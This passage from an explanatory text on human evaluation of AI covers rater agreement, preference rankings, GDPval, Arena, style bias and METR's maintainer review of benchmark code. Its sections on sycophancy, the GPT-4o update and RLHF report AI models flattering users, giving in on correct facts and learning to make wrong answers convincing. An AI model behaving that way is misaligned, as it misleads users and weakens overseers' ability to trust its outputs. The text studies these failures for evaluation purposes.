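Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The two raters' agreement exceeded chance by a little over a third of the maximum possible amount.

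Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If both raters had accepted 40, both had rejected 40 and they had again split on 20, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. A low kappa can therefore mean the raters were careless, or that nearly all the replies were good and the few hard cases caused the disagreement. It helps to report the table as well as kappa.

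Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha is more useful when there are more raters, when some of them skipped some items, or when they gave scores. Its formula is

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the replies. For the table above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. The difference matters more with scores. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Alpha lets the developer choose a measure of distance, such as the squared difference, which counts the first disagreement as 1 and the second as 16.

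### Counting disagreements and ties

The developer still has to decide what to do with the 20 disputed replies. The assistant's acceptance rate is 70 per cent if a reply needs both raters' approval and 90 per cent if it needs only one. A third rater could break the ties, but a reply that two out of three people accept will still annoy some users. Reading the disputed replies can also help. If most involve double bookings, the instructions probably need a rule about them. If most involve jokes, the raters may differ in taste, and a stricter instruction would hide a real difference between users.

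Ties raise a similar problem in comparisons. Suppose the new version wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45 per cent if ties count as losses, 55 per cent if each counts as half a win, 56 per cent if the developer drops them, and 65 per cent if they count as wins. The developer should pick one of these rules before seeing the votes, and publish all three counts so that readers can apply a different rule.

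### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A win rate is enough for two versions. With a dozen, the developer would have to compare 66 pairs, and many of those pairs might have few votes or none. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every version a single score *s* and uses the gap between two scores to predict who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

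Only the gaps matter, so the developer can set one version's score to zero. Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that A wins.

If the new version wins 60 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and multiplies the gap by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. On that scale, a 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

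Gaps add up, so the model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is 0.81, so A should beat C about 69 per cent of the time.

Real votes rarely fit this pattern exactly. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times, and A beats C only 60 times. A program then finds the scores that make the full set of votes most likely. These are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, which predict that A beats B 57 per cent of the time and C 63 per cent of the time. Neither prediction matches the observed 60 per cent, but together they give A 120 wins, which is the correct total.

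The model is worse at representing preferences that run in a circle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also notes that such preferences are possible. Raters might prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its detail. If the preferred response wins 60 per cent of the time in each pair, the model gives all three the same score, although no two are evenly matched.

The basic formula does not account for ties. An analyst can count each tie as half a win, or use an extension that also estimates how often ties occur, as Petrova and colleagues did. The analyst can also correct for a bias towards the left-hand reply by replacing the gap between the scores with *s*<sub>left</sub> − *s*<sub>right</sub> + *b* and estimating *b* along with the scores. If *b* were 0.2, the left-hand reply would win 55 per cent of the time against a reply with the same score.

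### GDPval: experts judge work from their own occupation

OpenAI favoured expertise in most of these decisions when it built *GDPval*, a test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurse, lawyer and concierge, and had people grade models' work on 220 of them. Professionals with at least four years' experience based the tasks on their own work and often attached reference files. In one task, a concierge at a golf club has to write a formatted guide to managing reservations.

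Each grader worked in the occupation that the task came from. Graders received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their choice in writing. The main result for each model was how often the graders preferred its work to a human professional's. A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do it.

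Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. This let the researchers separate inconsistency in the model from disagreement among the graders.

Patwardhan and colleagues found 71 per cent agreement between experts. They scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between two experts' scores from 1. If one expert chose a tie and the other a win, this therefore counts as half an agreement.

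This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. For a model that wins half the time and never ties, two graders choosing at random would agree on 50 per cent of the comparisons. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 per cent of the time, random graders with the same win rate would agree about 78 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Patwardhan and colleagues report higher agreement on weaker models and attribute it to clearer differences in quality, but some of it may come from this higher chance level. They considered kappa and alpha less suitable because their grades have an order. That objection is fair for plain kappa, but alpha has a version for ordered grades, so they could have reported a corrected figure too.

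The design controlled who graded the work and what they saw, but the blinding was incomplete. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who recognised these habits could tell which work came from a machine.

The graders also had some freedom over what to value. Their explanations show that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude came first in GDPval, but a firm that cares mostly about correct calculations might rank the two differently.

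Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. The researchers asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 per cent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23 per cent of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

The headline figures count ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons in 2025. In a later conference poster on *GDPval*, the top model scores about 74 per cent. A model only as good as the professionals would reach that score if nearly half of all comparisons were ties, so the experts probably did prefer the top model's work on the whole.

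GDPval gives the model full instructions and one attempt at the task. In a similar test of the scheduling assistant, experienced executive assistants would compare its bookings with those made by a fellow professional. The test could show whether the assistant made a sensible choice, but not whether it would ask which John the user meant when the request was unclear.

### Arena: visitors judge answers to their own questions

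Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, leaves most of these choices to the public. A visitor types any request, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear don't count, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors choose the models themselves.

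Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant. In this respect they may be better judges than hired experts. But nobody tells them what to value or makes them check the facts, and people who enjoy testing chatbots may want different things from the average office worker.

Each conversation normally gets one vote, so the votes alone can't show how often two people would agree about the same pair of answers. To measure this, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time.

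Those figures are higher than GDPval's 71 per cent, but the comparison isn't fair. Choosing between two chatbot answers is simpler than judging a day's professional work, and one of the weaker models, Llama 2 13B, was far behind GPT-4-Turbo. The study is also from 2024, and agreement may be lower now that the leading models are so close in quality.

Arena applies more controls when analysing votes than on the voting page. It removes conversations in which a model reveals its identity, as well as votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The site shows new and leading models more often than others, so it weights the votes to compensate. If it had shown one pair of models four times as often as another, each vote on the first pair would count a quarter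 as much as a vote on the second. Without these weights, a model's score could depend on which opponents it was paired with.

The site can also introduce new biases when it changes how it collects votes. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the left-hand answer, and that a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. These terms correct for the average effect of each bias but don't identify the individual votes it changed.

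Small gaps on the leaderboard mean very little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, put Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 ± 4. A two-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 50.3 per cent. The top ten all scored above 1,492, so even the leader should beat the tenth model only about 52 per cent of the time. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each position and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

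AI companies can also use the site to test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing and the selective reporting of scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and reports only the highest score, that score will be about 8 points too high on average. Under its current policy, Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but the company can still release the version that appeals most to Arena's visitors, which may not be the one that books meetings most reliably.

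## What do human raters miss?

Mathematical questions are a good test of whether voters favour correct answers, because an answer is right or wrong whatever the voter thinks. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that visitors to Arena cast between April and July 2025. They used GPT-5.2 to select 2,773 mathematical questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then each judged whether the competing answers were correct. Their analysis of these questions covers the 2,143 cases in which the two models agreed.

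In 23 per cent of those cases, or about 490, one answer was right and the other was wrong. Voters picked the right one 74 per cent of the time. Jung and colleagues don't state how they counted ties. If the remaining 26 per cent includes ties, many of those voters may have seen no difference between the answers, since 27.5 per cent of votes across the whole dataset were ties or "both are bad". If it doesn't, about one voter in four preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Some voters certainly preferred the wrong answer, mostly on complex formulas or exact calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots, which few people would work through by hand.

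Because language models judged correctness, some of the voters' apparent mistakes may be errors by the models. The analysis also leaves out 630 questions on which the two models disagreed. Those were probably harder than average, and voters may have done worse on them.

Both answers were right in another 67 per cent of cases, or about 1,440, and voters still named a winner in 56 per cent of those. These votes weren't necessarily mistakes, since one correct answer can be easier to follow than another. The correct answers they chose between tended to differ more in style than randomly paired answers did, but no single style won. GPT-5.2 labelled 50 per cent of the winners concise and 48 per cent elaborate, and an answer could get both labels.

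Voters also picked a winner in 79 per cent of more than 1,000 conversations consisting only of a greeting such as "hi there". Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary. Arbitrary votes would help each model about equally often, so they would mostly shrink the gaps between scores. But if most people prefer the warmer reply, these votes would raise warm models in the ranking.

### Length, layout and confident wording

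People may prefer an answer for how it looks. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes with a clear winner from compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. They added terms for length, formatting and language to a Bradley–Terry model, much as Arena adds one to correct for a bias towards the left-hand answer.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 per cent higher odds of winning. The same difference in length raised the odds by 8 per cent, and in variety of vocabulary by 17 per cent. If two models are otherwise equal, 11 per cent higher odds means winning 52.6 per cent of the time, and a model with one standard deviation more of all three would win about 58 per cent of the time. These advantages affect rankings because some models write this way in almost every answer. On the site's live leaderboard in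 July 2026, switching on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question, so the length-adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. Among answers of below-median length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 6 per cent among longer answers. This is roughly the pattern to expect if voters reward completeness but not padding.

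Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree more closely with seven benchmarks of ability, and found no sign that it did. The unadjusted ranking correlated slightly better with all seven (for example, 0.717 against 0.703 on a broad index from Epoch AI), but every difference was within the margin of error. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right while nobody knows how much of the style effect is bias.

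Bold text was associated with 16 per cent higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3 per cent higher odds when they voted after several. People who have read more of a conversation may rely less on formatting. However, users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

Human raters can mistake confident wording for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in 2023 that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) cite this early result in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Suppose one assistant writes "Priya is confirmed for 3:30 pm" and another writes "I've entered 3:30 pm, but I couldn't tell which time zone Priya is in". The first message sounds more competent, but the second lets the user know that the time zone needs checking.

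### What people say they value and what they reward

Most people say they want accurate answers, which seems inconsistent with votes for long or confident ones. Chen and colleagues looked for a mismatch between what people say they value and how they score answers in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, then held up to seven conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

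Participants rated helpfulness and factuality as most important, at 90 and 89 on average. The survey had no question about length, yet length had the strongest association with their scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, while an equal increase in relevance to the question was associated with 3.7 points. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and language typical of a refusal with scores 2.1 points lower.

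Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who said they valued a quality rewarded it more than other people did. They first measured each quality with a simple feature of the text. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. On these measures, participants who gave a quality one standard deviation more priority rewarded it by only 0.09 points more on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

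But an answer full of numbers and names can still be false, so the measure may be at fault. Chen and colleagues also used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model's answers were. The average difference then rose to 0.93 points. People who said they valued factuality did give relatively higher scores to models that others saw as factual.

This makes the participants look more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. They also perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone who sincerely values facts can end up rewarding length.

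Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length. To find out how long a confirmation should be, the developer of the scheduling assistant would probably do better to ask people "Would you like this message to be shorter?" than to ask how much they value conciseness.

The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so a longer answer may often have been more useful. The median answer in the French votes had 691 tokens. The large effect of length in PRISM may therefore not apply to current models.

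### Agreement with the user

Raters also tend to favour sycophantic answers, which agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Given a choice of which to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

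Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared what people like with how well a model sticks to a correct answer. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to agree and validate to different degrees, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. A simulated user then repeatedly pressed each version to accept an incorrect answer.

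| Version | Correct final answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective version received the lowest marks for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also earned less trust than the ordinary version.

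The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no right answers, and the participants never saw the versions give in on matters of fact. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked only the way it disagreed. The result is still a warning against choosing a model by user ratings alone, since the most accurate version would have ranked last in these ratings for respect and satisfaction.

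More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three sets of test questions. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated supportive answers about personal and work conflicts warmer than critical ones, but in most conditions their ratings fell when the support became excessive. Raters can apparently spot crude flattery, so the milder kind is more likely to distort an evaluation.

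A warm tone can also be useful in itself. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a map with help from a friendly or a direct chatbot. Both chatbots described the same route. Users of the friendly one were more satisfied, and 76 per cent of them found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent for the direct one. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when users seemed confused, which may have helped more than its tone did. A third group, which had plain written instructions and no chatbot, did best.

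### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with agreement in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, in training the update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version while others keep the old one. These tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good.

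Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable figures from users than to vague objections from a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI said it would add such tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

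OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company. Its assessment was early, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is plausible because a user who rates a reply is judging only that reply, while the harm from constant agreement may appear only over weeks. The expert testers were also human raters, and they came closer to noticing the problem because they spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

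A program could have caught part of the problem. In the scheduling test, Thursday is 10 December. After the assistant books Priya, the simulated user could write, "Are you sure? I think Thursday is the 11th." The check passes if the entry stays on the 10th. This would catch an assistant that abandons a correct fact when the user questions it, but a person or a model would still have to judge whether its replies were flattering.

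### Errors that take work to find

Even raters with no particular bias miss some errors because finding them takes work. Suppose Priya is in London this week, and the user in New York asks for a meeting with her at 3:30 pm her time. The assistant enters 15:30 New York time, which is 8:30 pm for Priya. It replies, "Priya is booked for Thursday at 3:30 pm. I hope the meeting goes well!" The reply is courteous and repeats the time in the request. To find the error, a rater has to know where Priya is, open the calendar entry and convert the time.

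Asking raters to compare replies could make the problem worse. If another assistant books the meeting correctly and replies, "Priya is booked for 10:30 am your time," a hurried rater might mark this reply down because the user asked for 3:30. The check from the start of the scheduling test would need only the correct time zone to make the conversion in every trial.

Ordinary chats contain errors of this kind too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 cases. Only 12 answers made factual claims, but 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, deliberately tested the model and caught it inventing things. Raters seem to catch errors mainly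 in subjects they already know, though the sample is too small to give a general error rate.

Training on human approval can make errors harder to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, in one case with rewards based on Chatbot Arena. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a question-answering test and 18.3 per cent on a programming test.

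The researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone. If people approve an error they can't see, training rewards whatever made the answer convincing. The GPT-4o episode about seven months later was a related failure on a far larger scale, but it involved flattery rather than well-hidden mistakes.

The models in that experiment are now old, and the time limits surely affected the result. Developers could give raters more time, and the experts in GDPval spent over an hour per comparison on average. But few developers can spend an hour on every reply about a meeting. A quicker remedy is to show the rater the calendar entry with the time converted to Priya's time zone, which makes the check easy.

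### Error or disagreement?

When raters disagree with a check or with one another, at least one of them may be wrong, or they may just want different things. It helps to ask whether the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the rater. A rater who prefers a response with the wrong sales tax has made a mistake, whereas preferring a short explanation to a long one is a matter of taste.

Strong feelings can obscure the difference between an answer a rater disagrees with and one that is wrong. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and sincerely disagreed with the factually correct replies, dismissing them as propaganda.

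Other political questions do depend on values. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts in the Arena data about political or historical disputes. Leaving out ties, 81 votes on these prompts compared an answer that took a side with one that presented several views, and the answer that took a side won 54 per cent of them. With so few votes, the true figure could plausibly lie between 44 and 65 per cent. Even a clear majority would show only that more of these voters liked answers that took a side, not that taking sides is correct. An overall ranking will therefore tend to favour the views of whichever groups vote most.

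Groups of raters also judge everyday conversations differently. Petrova and colleagues recruited raters by age, ethnicity and politics for their HUMAINE comparison of models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Older raters also called ties more often, in 12.5 per cent of overall verdicts for people aged 55 and over, compared with 9.7 per cent for people under 35. The gap was wider for task performance, where ties rose with age from 32 to 39 per cent, but every age group called ties on communication style at a similar rate. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people may have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do.

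We can't tell from these figures whether any group was mistaken. Participants chose their own topics, so people of different ages may have asked about different things. Younger raters may like a model for its style, which would be a matter of taste, but if they like it because they overlook its medical errors, they are wrong about something important. Health was the most common subject. To find out, someone would have to check the facts in the conversations. Until then, averaging the groups' ratings could hide either a group's mistake or a difference in taste.

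### When preference is the right measure

For qualities such as tone, warmth, layout, the amount of detail, and how easy a conversation feels, developers need to know what people prefer. If most users find a confirmation curt, a pass-or-fail check can't show that they are wrong. Termignon and colleagues designed the French site's ranking to reflect users' preferences rather than performance on particular tasks, and it's a reasonable measure of what the site's users prefer.

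Preferences can also follow correctness when voters can recognise it. In the Arena data that Jung and colleagues analysed, minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first on mathematics, where it was also fourth for accuracy. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers used a language model to explain these wins, and the explanation it generated was Claude's precision with structured data. This is only a guess, but it suggests that votes are more useful when developers look at those for the kind of task they care about.

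Votes are much weaker evidence about facts, privacy and safety, because a user can be satisfied with an answer that is false or reveals too much. Users know whether advice made them feel understood, but they may not learn for months whether it was good.

Human ratings also capture only part of an invitation's clarity, because a person may find it clear and still misunderstand it. The developer can test for misunderstanding by showing the invitation to several people and asking each what time Priya needs to join the meeting.

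## What happens when the same work is graded both ways?

Suppose an assistant handles 100 booking requests. The full meeting check passes 90 of the bookings, but an office manager who sees the requests and the calendar would keep only 65. The 25-point gap could have three causes.

| Cause of the gap | In the meeting test | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The check is too narrow | The check passes a one-minute entry at 15:30 | Ask the manager why each booking failed, and see whether a new rule would catch the fault |
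| The rater is inconsistent | The manager rejects a booking like one accepted last week | Have the manager grade known good work, or grade the same bookings twice |
| The two grades measure different qualities | The entry is correct, but its title is "mtg P" in an office that writes titles out in full | See whether other managers object to the same thing, and whether a correct booking can still have the fault |

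Each cause needs a different remedy. A better rule fixes a narrow check, and more raters or clearer instructions help with inconsistent ratings. If the grades measure different qualities, the developer should keep both.

### Four maintainers and 296 code changes

Software projects already grade code both ways. Programs test a proposed change, and then a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into the project) reads it and either accepts it or asks for revisions. In March 2026, a METR study applied this second step to SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that grades fixes with hidden tests. A model that scores 60 per cent on the benchmark has passed the tests on 60 per cent of the problems, but a maintainer might not accept all of those fixes.

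METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were used for a side check.

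The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. For each change, they gave a verdict, the main reason for any rejection, and an estimate of how close the change was to acceptable.

Maintainers accepted far fewer of the models' changes than passed the tests. The average gap was 34.9 percentage points on the raw figures and 24.2 points after an adjustment for strict reviewing. Together, these gaps imply that about 57.6 per cent of the changes passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 22.7 per cent, so they turned down roughly three in five of the changes that passed.

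### The human-written baseline

The adjustment is necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. A raw acceptance rate would count against the models some rejections that a competent person would also have received. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent:

adjusted rate = 34% / 68% = 50%

A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34 per cent of the time scores half as high as the human developers, whose changes they accept 68 per cent of the time. The average model's adjusted score is 22.7 / 0.68 ≈ 33.4 per cent, which is 24.2 points below its test score of 57.6 per cent. The test scores need no such adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

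Using the formula to estimate how much of the code is acceptable means assuming that maintainers accept 68 per cent of acceptable changes, whoever wrote them, and reject every unacceptable one. If they instead accept one unacceptable change in ten, the true share *q* satisfies 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34, so *q* is about 41 per cent and the adjusted figure of 50 per cent is too high. But the comparison with people is also unfair to the models in some ways, because most human developers revise their code after feedback, and a maintainer may have recognised a change that was already in the project.

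The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its published margins of error. The true acceptance rate for such code could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even at the low end, strict reviewing doesn't explain the whole gap.

Most of the rejected human changes were close to acceptance. The maintainers put the average human change 90 per cent of the way there, and about 85 per cent of the changes at least 80 per cent of the way. Small objections do not fully explain the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgements. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptance, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

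The maintainers rejected 32 per cent of the human changes, which their projects had already accepted. Their judgement may have been inconsistent, or the projects' standards may have risen since the code was accepted. Two people would have to review the same changes to separate these explanations. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but only one of them reviewed each change, so the study has no agreement statistic such as kappa.

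The same problem affects the comparison between projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the large gap there could come from weak tests, high standards or an unusually strict maintainer. Maintainers sometimes saw several solutions to the same problem in successive batches, and they did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient as they went on, which is some evidence against one kind of inconsistency.

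### Why maintainers rejected code that had passed

The reasons for rejection help to separate a narrow check from a difference in what the two grades measure.

| Main reason | What was wrong | Could a better test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core function | The change doesn't solve the reported problem, or has a bug | Usually, with a test of the case that went wrong |
| Damage to other code | The change solves the problem but breaks something else | Usually, with tests of the affected parts |
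| Code quality | The code is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions | Partly, since programs can check formatting but not whether a solution fits the project |

Maintainers also rejected some changes without recording a specific reason. Each rejection is counted under only one main reason, so code with both a bug and poor style may be counted only under the bug. Poor style is therefore probably more common than its count indicates.

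When tests pass a fix that doesn't work or that breaks other code, the result is a false pass, and the remedy is to write more tests. Rejections for quality are different because the tests were never meant to measure quality. A program could check line lengths and naming rules, but a maintainer may object that a fix duplicates an existing function, or handles one special case where the project prefers a general solution. Few people could write a rule for such objections before seeing the code.

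Some of the functional rejections may be wrong. METR had placed the changes in old versions of the projects, so the maintainers did not have the automated tests and style checks they normally see during a review. They knew the code had passed a test-based grader, but they had no test results to consult when they suspected a bug.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet also produced more changes that passed the tests despite a broken core function. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Opus 4's changes than of 3.7 Sonnet's, but Opus 4 was still an improvement because it failed only on quality on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5's further gains came mostly from better quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

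This difference can change which model looks better. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. GPT-5 reached 39 minutes and Opus 4 reached 35 when tests judged the work, but the estimates fell to 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 minutes for Opus 4 when maintainers judged it. Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures, though its figure fell from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, and the difference between 2 and 4 minutes is too small to show which model is better. The drop from the tests to the maintainers is much larger and appears for every model.

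### Failed tests, single attempts and old problems

The main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. This is risky for SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct fixes. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected valid code for only one of the 27 problems (3.7 per cent), and correcting for that rate made little difference.

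One in 27 is reassuring but not conclusive. The sample came from a pilot and a later check and was not random. Even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 8 per cent of all changes despite a failed test, or 12 per cent after adjustment, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

The models also had only one attempt at each problem. A human developer whose code breaks a project's conventions gets a comment, fixes the code and resubmits it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The review favoured the models in one respect, because maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would normally require.

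The problems are old and small, with an average human solution of about 17 lines, and the newest model tested is Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may write code that fits a project better, so the study is weak evidence of how large the gap is now. The gap may have been widening, since acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores did, but this estimate has a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

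### The earlier study of 18 tasks

A smaller study from August 2025 had prompted these questions. In it, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks were much bigger than those in the later study. They took the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average, and the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines.

The agent passed all the hidden tests in 38 per cent (±19 percentage points) of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, looking for five faults, and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

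| Fault | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

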